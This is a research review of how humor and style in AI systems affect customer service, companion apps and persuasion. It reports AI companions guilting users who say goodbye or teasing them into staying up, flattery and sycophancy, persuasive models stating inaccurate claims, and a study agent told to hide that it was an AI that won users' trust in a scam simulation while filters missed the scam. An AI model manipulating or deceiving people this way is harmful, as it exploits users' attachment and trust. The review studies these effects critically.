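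Whether this matters depends on why people rate AI-made ads lower. If they just dislike AI, the joke may reduce a prejudice unrelated to the quality of the backpack. But if they worry that an AI-generated picture of a burger looks nothing like the burger the restaurant serves, their caution is useful and the joke weakens it. The experiments didn't compare accurate pictures with misleading ones, so they don't show whether the joke reduced prejudice or useful caution.

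The stakes would be higher if the warranty assistant joked about earning a commission. The customer might understand the disclosure but still give too little weight to the bias in the assistant's advice. A test of such a disclosure would have to check both whether customers remembered the commission and whether they adjusted their choice.

### When the chatbot gets it wrong

Customers are harder to amuse after something has gone wrong. In *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) found that humanlike chatbots could lower angry customers' satisfaction, opinion of the company and intention to buy again. They argue that such chatbots raise unrealistic expectations. They studied human likeness in general rather than humor, but a joke could raise expectations in a similar way.

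The experiments on joking apologies disagree. In *The Impact of AI's Response Method on Service Recovery Satisfaction*, people read about or watched an AI that failed a customer and then either apologized plainly or made fun of itself. In Seo (2024), in *Comparing the Effects of Courteous vs. Humorous Apologies for Chatbot Service Recovery*, 138 people in South Korea imagined that a T-shirt they had ordered was late. They asked a working chatbot when it would arrive, and the chatbot couldn't help and apologized either courteously or humorously. The last row of the table comes from Seo and the others from the first paper. Satisfaction runs from 1 to 7:

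| What went wrong | Joking apology | Serious apology |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gave wrong answers about VR glasses | 3.85 | 3.12 |
| Chatbot gave wrong answers about chocolate | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Mall robot needed five or six attempts to understand a request | 4.91 | 4.12 |
| Mall robot sent the customer to the wrong place | 4.18 | 4.04 |
| Chatbot couldn't say when a late order would arrive | 1.97 | 2.38 |

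The first paper explains the mall robot's results by distinguishing a flawed process from a failed outcome. A joke compensated for an annoying conversation if the customer eventually got to the right shop, but did little for someone who ended up in the wrong place. This distinction also fits Seo's result, since the customer in that study still had no T-shirt and no delivery date.

However, the joking apology helped in the experiments on VR glasses and chocolate, where the chatbot gave customers wrong information. The paper counts that as a failed outcome, so the distinction can't explain all of the paper's own results.

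A simpler explanation is that people preferred the fuller apology. In the first paper, the joking AI said it had bragged about its abilities, wasn't smart at all and was very sorry. The serious one said only that it was sorry not to have solved the problem and hoped to help next time. In Seo's experiment, the courteous chatbot apologized repeatedly, while the humorous one used a lighter tone with emoji and the Korean equivalent of "haha". Both papers found that people were more satisfied with an apology that seemed sincere. A fair comparison would use the same full apology in both conditions and add a joke to only one.

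People gave Seo's humorous apology only 3.87 out of 7 for humor and 2.03 for courtesy. The results may reflect customers' dislike of flippant apologies more than how they would react to a good joke.

Other studies also have conflicting results. Science Says' *Humor makes it easier to forgive AI mistakes* summarizes four experiments by Yuguang Xie and colleagues with 1,919 people. After a wrong product recommendation, people were up to 47.8% more forgiving when the AI made fun of itself and up to 33.9% more forgiving when it made a friendly joke. These figures are presumably differences in ratings, not in the number of customers who forgave the AI.

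By contrast, *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* (2025) reports two studies in which a company's jokes about its own failure made customers uncomfortable, less forgiving and less likely to return. A conference version, *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor* (2022), used scenarios about an online shop and a restaurant, and attributed the lower forgiveness to customers feeling that the company was being dishonest. Customers may judge a company more harshly than a chatbot for joking about its own failure, because the company can decide to fix the problem.

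The type of joke could matter too. *Self-enhancing or self-deprecating* (2025) compared two types of joke from imperfect hotel robots in three imagined scenarios. People were more willing to keep using the robot when it joked about the positive side of its failings than when it mocked itself, apparently because it seemed more playful and expert. This was especially true for standardized services and luxury hotels. The result doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, who compared self-deprecating jokes only with friendly jokes and with no joke.

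### Who wants a joke after a mistake?

The most convincing explanation for the disagreement is how serious the customer's problem was. According to Science Says, the benefit of humor in Xie and colleagues' experiments disappeared when the AI refused a refund that the customer was owed. Benign violation theory predicts something like this, because a wrong color suggestion for a sweater is easier to see as harmless than losing money is. The 2025 *Perils* paper likewise found that people felt more discomfort when they saw the joking message as less harmless.

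Whether a joke helps after a failure may also depend on what the customer wants. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarizes three scenario studies, with 780 people in total, of service robots that made fun of themselves after a failure. People who wanted pleasure forgave the joking robot more because it seemed warm, while those who wanted efficiency forgave the serious one more because it seemed competent. A joke may therefore suit a resort robot that has spilled a guest's drink better than a bank chatbot helping someone with a blocked card.

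A person's sense of power might also matter. In the chocolate experiment, the joking apology helped people who generally felt powerful much more than those who didn't. This result is less reliable, because the researchers divided people by their questionnaire scores and no obvious pattern in the other studies supports it.

A joke's timing could explain some of the remaining conflict. Schanke and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Van Dolen and others in which humor in online service helped when customers liked how things were going but made bad feelings worse when they didn't. A joke that admits the mistake at least responds to the customer's problem, while an unrelated joke during a frustrating conversation suggests that the chatbot hasn't detected the problem.

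All of these experiments on failure asked people to imagine the loss. Seo's used a real chatbot, but the participants weren't actually waiting for a T-shirt. People may forgive a late parcel more easily when they haven't paid for it.

### What would count as harm?

Higher sales alone don't show that a joke harmed anyone. If the warranty assistant's joke keeps a customer reading long enough to find a plan that suits them, the customer and the seller both benefit. It does harm if it leads customers to buy plans they wouldn't have chosen after carefully comparing prices and exclusions.

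None of these studies measured whether customers made worse purchases. Schanke and colleagues came closest, since they recorded real decisions about offers of different sizes. But they didn't report what customers could have got for their clothes elsewhere or whether customers later regretted the deal. The other sales studies measured intentions to buy a backpack, burger or raincoat, and participants didn't have to pay for the product.

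The same field experiment is also the only one here that recorded customers sharing personal data, but it doesn't show that they shared too much.

The most likely harm from humor may be that customers drop their complaints, which these experiments didn't measure. Companies naturally treat forgiveness as a success, but it can cost customers money. Suppose a company owes 1,000 customers a $40 refund each. If 700 claim it after a serious apology, but only 650 do after a joking one because they are in a better mood, customers collect $2,000 less even though the company's satisfaction scores rise.

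Xie and colleagues' finding about refused refunds is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people don't readily laugh off a serious loss. But jokes worked best after small failures, and people give up most easily on small sums. A forgiveness score doesn't show whether a customer calmed down and still got the $40 or decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

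## Could humor deepen attachment to AI companions in harmful ways?

Humor could plausibly make people more attached to an AI companion than is good for them, but the main studies of companion apps haven't tested this. They show that the apps often pressure people who try to leave, sometimes playfully. Claims about how jokes would affect someone over months of conversation are mostly inference.

### Why long conversations pay

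Companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai let people talk with an AI friend, romantic partner or fictional character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) puts the number of users worldwide in the hundreds of millions. Many users become very attached. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

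Companion companies earn money from subscriptions, ads and in-app purchases, so they generally gain when people stay longer. A companion's jokes can benefit the company just by keeping someone talking, while the washing machine assistant's jokes help the seller only if the customer buys something.

### What happens when people say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of conversations and found that between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, with the share rising above half in some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the app a chance to respond.

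The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat, and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, though the paper calls all 1,200 "real farewells". Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%. Other figures circulate, including "nearly half" in the paper's discussion section, but only 37.4% matches the counts.

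The manipulative replies used six tactics. The most common (34%) was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), or described holding the user back (13%). A few (3%) carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

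None of the six is a form of humor, and the researchers didn't record whether a reply was playful. "You're leaving already?" could be a complaint or a tease, and grabbing someone's arm could be part of a game in a role-play chat. The audit therefore can't show how often the apps joked to keep people from leaving.

### Do these tactics work?

The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments, but the paper describes three. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The experimenters then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. People could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

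In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Their ratings are in the last column:

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Likelihood of quitting the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
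| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The widely quoted figure of 14 comes from the second row, where people sent 3.37 more messages than after a neutral reply, or more than 14 times the neutral average of 0.23. The effect was about three messages and 82 seconds. If it happened every day and never wore off, it would take up a little over eight hours a year. The lost time is therefore a small worry compared with what repeated pressure might do to someone already attached.

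It also matters that these people said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, not because they had decided to leave. Anyone curious about Jessie's "one more thing" had to write back to hear it.

Questionnaire answers suggest that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about 43% of them people replied politely, and in 75% they repeated that they were leaving. Only 3.8% of people responded with humor or playfulness. The researchers measured humor only in the users' replies, not in the companion's messages.

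The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on rapport. Guilt might depend on rapport, because people had no reason to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had just met but might after months of daily conversation. De Freitas and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

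Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit the app, while the "one more thing" reply did not. De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people aren't very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That is slightly too strong, because participants did rate the reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't seem to hold it against the app.

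*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a talk summary, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they think the companion is trying to manipulate them. This may be the best reason to worry about humor here. If a joke made a manipulative reply seem innocent, people might lose the protection that suspicion gives them.

### How jokes could work over months

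Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, describe designs that exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships, so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. The examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on Character.ai. The paper lists seven patterns:

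- starting arguments with users
- isolating them from other people
- faking intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- asking them for care
- praising them too much
- making them doubt their own judgment

Humor isn't on the list, but some of the examples are playful. The researchers selected them and didn't report how common they were, so the examples show only that such replies occur.

Private jokes may make an AI companion harder to replace. In one observed exchange, a user complained that dark romance novels had become boring, and ChatGPT welcomed the user to a club for burnt-out readers, with a population of "you, me" and a pile of brooding love interests. We can only infer that a companion could keep such a joke going for months and that the user would grow more attached as a result. Hall's finding that happy couples tend to share humor makes this plausible, but it is a correlation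 and concerns people. Users told Hiniker and colleagues that a companion no longer felt like the same relationship after an update, so losing a familiar personality can hurt, but nobody measured how much of the loss was about jokes.

Companions also adapt to people's moods, which could help them joke at the right moment. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analyzed 17,822 emotional conversations that users shared on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots tended to match the user's emotion, and on average expressed more love and optimism than users did. "Laughs" was among the words that most distinguished the chatbots' messages from the users'. Written laughter might make people feel more similar to a companion, as recorded laughter did in Kurtz and Algoe's experiment, but this too is an inference.

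The Reddit study omits much of what we would want to know about humor. The researchers analyzed eight emotions but not amusement, although the classifier they used has a label for it. The shared conversations averaged only 6.4 messages and were probably users' most unusual ones. The researchers also didn't measure whether users became more attached when chatbots matched their moods.

Humor might also make leaving unpleasant. Suppose someone tells a companion that it's time for bed, and the companion answers, "Fine, leave me for your pillow." The joke is harmless, and may even make leaving easier, if the companion then says good night. But if it sulks or teases the user every night, the user may start to put off going to bed. In the closest observed example, a user who may well have been a minor was worried about a 9 o'clock curfew, and the companion applied lighthearted pressure to stay: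 "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." No study has followed users to see whether repeated teasing changes when they leave, and the teasing could just as easily annoy them. After the first farewell experiment, several participants complained on Reddit that the companion had been clingy or possessive.

Joking can also make pressure easier to deny, as in the neighbor joke from the washing machine shop. One user noticed that Google's Gemini had been quietly complimenting them and asked about it. Gemini replied, "I'm being totally objective; you're just genuinely good." Gemini denied the flattery while adding to it, and a companion could brush off a complaint about the pillow line just as easily. The exchange was observed, but the idea that such replies stop people from resisting is an inference.

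An AI companion that treats everything as a game may also never tell a user that a joke has stopped being funny. Chu and colleagues used an AI classifier that labeled 60% to 70% of the replies to sexual or violent messages as playing along or flirting. These labels are rough, since they matched those of human judges only 61% of the time, and playing along isn't always joking.

### The scam experiment

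In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks or months befriending someone by text, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the friendly stage in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. For a week, 22 people texted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and was instructed to hide that it was an AI.

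On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% of participants (about ten people) installed it for the AI, and 18% (about four) for the human. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports average trust ratings of 3.78 out of 5 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. Neither partner asked for money, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have invested.

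The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app it claimed to have helped improve. Trying something a friend has worked on is more of a personal favor, which could explain some of the gap.

Friendly banter was part of the AI's script. Its male character was witty and occasionally made self-deprecating jokes, and its female character was quick-witted. But the human partners had similar characters and the same instructions. The researchers didn't count jokes or compare the witty AI with a serious one, so we can't tell whether banter contributed to the trust.

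The participants' comments suggest that they liked the AI more for its attention than for its humor. They described it as caring, positive and a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". The agent also restarted conversations after long silences, and participants sent it far more messages than they sent the human. A week of such reliable interest could lead people to like the AI even without jokes.

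Banter may be hard for automated filters to interpret. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues ran three content filters on 250 AI-written conversations that simulated the early stages of such a scam. None of the filters recognized the scam. One flagged an affectionate, teasing line about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

The experiment took place in early 2025. Anthropic told Greenberg that the model is no longer available and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers reply that this figure probably covers conversations that include the request for money, which are much easier to recognize as scams than weeks of friendly chat.

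### The case for a funny companion

De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. This suggests that good listening helps, but it's unclear whether jokes would add anything. Chu and colleagues mention that heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

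None of these studies asked users how much they value a companion's humor, though many probably value it a lot. One of the two main themes in the Reddit conversations was role-play with characters from games and anime, in which banter is part of the fun. People who stay up for a funny conversation may be spending their evening as they want to. In the farewell experiments, by contrast, enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed.

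Longer conversations alone therefore don't show that humor does harm. It would be more worrying if people regularly stayed longer than they had meant to, lost sleep, spent more than they had planned or saw less of their friends, which could happen even if they enjoyed the jokes.

### What the law covers

Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years, hundreds in all. Most would require reminders that the user is talking to an AI but wouldn't restrict manipulative design.

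California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the main laws on companions and minors. As signed, it requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It also requires safeguards against sexual content for minors and a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. It doesn't apply to bots used only for customer service, so the warranty assistant would be exempt. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires similar reminders to users of all ages that the companion isn't human.

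Neither law is about humor. A joke that encouraged self-harm could fall under the safety rules, but the pillow joke would be legal even if a companion told it to a 13-year-old every night.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI probably won't make its jokes much less charming. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Bower and Steyvers likewise found that labeling a joke as AI-written hardly affected how funny people found it. A reminder to take a break may still help by giving a teenager a natural point to stop.

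The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering playful pressure. It prohibits AI that uses manipulative techniques or exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, but both bans apply only where significant harm results or is likely. Teasing a child into staying up night after night might qualify, but someone would have to show that the harm came from the teasing and not just from an enjoyable app.

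A law banning particular phrases would be easy to evade, because a company could turn "Please don't leave" into a joke. Hiniker and colleagues suggest that companies should never optimize chatbots for engagement or attachment, a rule that would cover jokes without having to define them. They also propose replacing the single companion with a changing team of chatbots, so that users become less attached to any one. That would make private jokes harder to keep up, and some users would miss them.

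## How much could humor matter when an AI gives advice or argues a case?

Humor probably adds little when an AI can offer many facts, though nobody has tested this directly. In the largest experiments, AI changed more minds when it made more factual claims, and in one smaller experiment a friendlier style made the AI less convincing. Humor might matter more in a short exchange, or if it keeps people using an assistant that later advises them.

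### Facts compared with other strategies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that tried to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions:

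- give plenty of facts and evidence
- draw out the person's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing
- tell stories
- show that other people agree
- appeal to the person's own moral values
- use the rhetoric of parliamentary debates
- choose freely among all of these
- just be as persuasive as possible

None of the instructions mentioned humor. The models may have joked anyway, but the researchers didn't count jokes.

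Models told to use facts shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. The next-best instruction shifted them about 1.4 points more than this basic instruction. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction, although both have worked well in research on human persuaders.

This makes a large effect of humor look unlikely. In Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis, humor improved attitudes by a d of 0.24. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 30, that would be about 7 points, or three times what the models gained from being told to use facts. It seems more likely that this average, which comes from ads and one-way messages, doesn't carry over to a political argument with a model that is already persuasive, though humor could be an exceptionally good strategy that political researchers have overlooked.

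Hackenburg and colleagues also counted 466,769 factual claims in the conversations. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was .76, but its 95% interval ran from .05 to .99, so its strength is very uncertain. An instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or lengthen its replies, and counting claims can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the claims.

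The researchers also trained a system to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one factual claim per conversation. No one asked the models for jokes, but if jokes were very persuasive, the system should have learned to favor them. However, it could only pick from what the models had written, and a model arguing about immigration policy may seldom write a joke.

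The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A rapid list of repair statistics, some of them wrong, is therefore probably a greater concern than a joke from the assistant in the washing machine shop.

### AI against expert persuaders

A year later, some of the same researchers compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI changed more minds than the human persuaders did, even though they included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

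Of those debaters, 43 then trained against the AI. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters. The table shows how far each persuader moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unpolitical:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Shift in opinion |
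|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | about 13.9 |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89). But that is a small number of groups, and they differed in many ways besides their claims.

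The limits also lowered people's enjoyment by 6.4 points out of 100 and their sense that the AI understood them by 6.8, while ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably take this difference as a sign that information mattered more than warmth. But since enjoyment and persuasion fell together, the experiment can't rule out that some of the AI's advantage came from being more enjoyable.

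A joke leaves less room for facts in a short message. A 20-word joke takes up more than a third of a 55-word message but only 7% of a 294-word one. If jokes replaced two of the slower AI's 12 claims, the rate from the 2025 experiments suggests a loss of about 0.6 points, which the jokes would have to offset. An AI without limits could add the joke and keep all its facts.

The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so this isn't a fair test of storytelling, and nobody asked them about jokes.

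In the last experiment, the AI competed with 18 professional fundraisers to raise money for Save the Children. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over what people gave after an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, and people also found it more empathetic and enjoyable than the fundraisers.

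Text removes much of the human charm that this result seems to count against. Fundraisers normally work face to face, where they can time a joke and see how someone reacts. We can therefore infer little from the result about a fundraiser at the door, or about an AI with a voice and good timing.

Making more claims may persuade people because it gives them more chances to hear one that matters to them. They may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, like the students in Petty's tuition example who had nothing at stake. People in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = .05). An AI evidently doesn't need jokes to distract people from its false claims.

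### Friendly, gloomy and chatty advisers

Experiments on an AI's manner come closer to testing humor, but none of them varied the AI's use of jokes. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

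The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but in one of four styles. The warm version praised people's questions and used emojis. The "contextualized" version explained the arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. A third version combined the two styles, and a neutral version used neither.

The neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and contextualization alone each made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. With both, the drop was 3.6 points smaller than with the neutral assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. Decisions hardly varied by style, with 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejecting it after the chat.

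Jokes could fail for the same reasons as the praise and emojis. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and that the analogies diluted the arguments with material unrelated to flood budgets. The laundry joke is also unrelated to the warranty the customer is asking about. But a good joke, unlike "Great question," can make a speaker seem clever. People who rated the assistant as more competent moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it moved less, so a joke's effect may depend on whether it makes the assistant seem competent or builds emotional trust. However, people gave those ratings after making their decision, so the ratings may partly reflect it.

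Neither warmth nor contextualization had a clear effect of its own once the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the replies. The flood scenario also had no right answer, so it can't show whether a friendly manner leads people to make worse decisions.

People don't have to like an AI to be persuaded by it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk to one of eight charity chatbots, which were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot trusted it less and thought it less competent, yet they tended to donate more.

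This is only a tendency, and the chatbots' overall personalities didn't affect donations. Genç's earlier research had found that people were more inclined to give to an optimistic chatbot. But the result is a useful warning for anyone studying humor, because a cheerful joke might make people trust a charity's chatbot more but give less, perhaps because the cause seemed less urgent, as the dangers did in Schiro's humorous ads.

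A chatty manner seems more dangerous when the information is false. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each person asked it one question and got a wrong answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the wrong answers more credible in the more conversational style.

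The researchers, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, argue that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. A joke might do the same, since it makes software sound more like a person. But the experiment didn't isolate humor from other conversational features. It also gave people only false information, so it can't measure discernment, which is how often people accept good advice minus how often they accept bad advice. If the chatty version also made true answers more credible by the same amount, people would have believed more false claims about ginger, but their discernment wouldn't have changed.

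Other evidence suggests that flattery is associated with successful persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered puzzles, such as which way a helium balloon moves when a car speeds up, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The researchers classified 3,563 conversations by 14 features. When an AI adviser flattered someone in its first message, the odds that the person would be persuaded were about 2.5 times as high, after controlling for how the person had opened the conversation.

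Flattery wasn't assigned at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed persuadable. Flattery clearly isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles, yet people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Both agreement figures include people who had agreed from the start. Humor wasn't one of the 14 features. Asking people about their lives and hobbies, which may be the closest of them to friendly small talk, had no reliable relation to success.

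The high success rate also leaves little room for humor to help. Even on the first puzzle, before it had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Most of the answers it argued for at that point were correct, so accepting them was often sensible. But if an adviser already persuades 83% of people without joking, humor could add at most 17 percentage points.

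Pleasant advice can still be good advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a measurably sycophantic model, one that tended to flatter people and confirm what they already thought. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it still made people's answers more accurate on average. A more sycophantic version did less to bring people's choices together, so the flattery did some harm, but the useful information outweighed it. Humor could similarly weaken an AI's advice slightly while leaving it worth having.

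### Do people argue with AI at all?

A joke can only remove objections that people would otherwise have raised, and people seem to raise fewer objections when talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had first said. People argued less when they thought their partner was an AI, and they changed their minds more.

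The reason seems to be that people see little point in arguing with software. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance.

Suppose a customer would raise four objections to the warranty with a salesperson but only two with an assistant. A joke that halved the objections would remove two for the salesperson but only one for the assistant. The organ donation experiment by Betsch and colleagues also suggests that the effect of a joke may be small to begin with.

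However, people may keep quiet without being convinced. For example, someone may doubt a chatbot's sales pitch but think it is silly to argue with it. Tomaino's participants did change their minds more, which suggests that at least some of the objections they didn't voice never occurred to them. A joke might still reduce doubts that people keep to themselves, and a transcript wouldn't show this.

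People can scrutinize advice by questioning it as well as by arguing with it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people openly disagreed in 29% of conversations with AI advisers and 39% of those with human ones, which fits Tomaino's account. Yet they asked probing questions more often with AI (51% compared with 42%). The comparison is rough because the AI figures come from four experiments and the human figures from only one. Still, people seem quite willing to question an AI, even if they contradict it less often.

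Joking could even make people argue more with an AI. If they hold back because they think software has no opinions to change, an assistant with a sense of humor may seem more like somebody worth arguing with. Schanke and colleagues suspected something similar when customers became more sensitive to price with a more humanlike chatbot. So we can't assume that jokes would lower scrutiny further, and nobody has added them to an experiment like Tomaino's.

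### Warning labels and fact-checks

Labels can make people think less of an AI without clearly changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw a warning banner above the chat. The mildest warning said only that the chatbot was AI, another added that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, and the strongest also said that this harms relationships and well-being.

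The mildest label made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the two stronger ones as d, compared with no label:

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Seeing the chatbot as objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Believing oneself in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
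| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The results in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them.

The title overstates this. The reduction of 0.09 in people's belief that they were right is not much smaller than the reduction of 0.11 in perceived objectivity, and the experiment doesn't show that the two differ. The researchers treated 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, but the 95% intervals for believing oneself in the right extended to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. The labels may therefore have helped slightly, though they clearly didn't help a lot.

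The labels also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and that feeling may be how a flattering chatbot influences them. A label could likewise leave rapport from jokes intact. A banner saying that the assistant jokes to sell warranties might lower customers' opinion of the shop without changing what they buy. A more specific warning could work better, as one did against sarcastic arguments in the study that Compton and van der Linden describe.

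Checking the facts seems more promising than a general warning. In *Chat but Verify*, the paper behind the Penn State experiment, Liao and Sundar also tested ways to verify the chatbot's health claims. Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button to check the answer before they could go on, and a third group could choose whether to click it. The rest had no such tool. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked.

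People who choose to check may be more skeptical to begin with, but this doesn't bias the results for the compulsory button, which everyone in that group had to click. A check also deals with the claim itself, so it should work however charming the chatbot is. But it doesn't help the half who don't click when it's optional. A customer who is enjoying the conversation may not want to stop and check the price of a repair. An experiment could test this by comparing how often people click after a joke and after a plain reply.

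Learning the right answer afterwards also helps people tell good advisers from bad ones. When Jones and colleagues told people the correct answer after each puzzle, an adviser that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong only 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that may be due to chance. Warranty customers get such feedback very late, if at all, so a joking assistant could give them bad advice for years before enough washing machines broke down to reveal the problem.

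### Persuasion outside the laboratory

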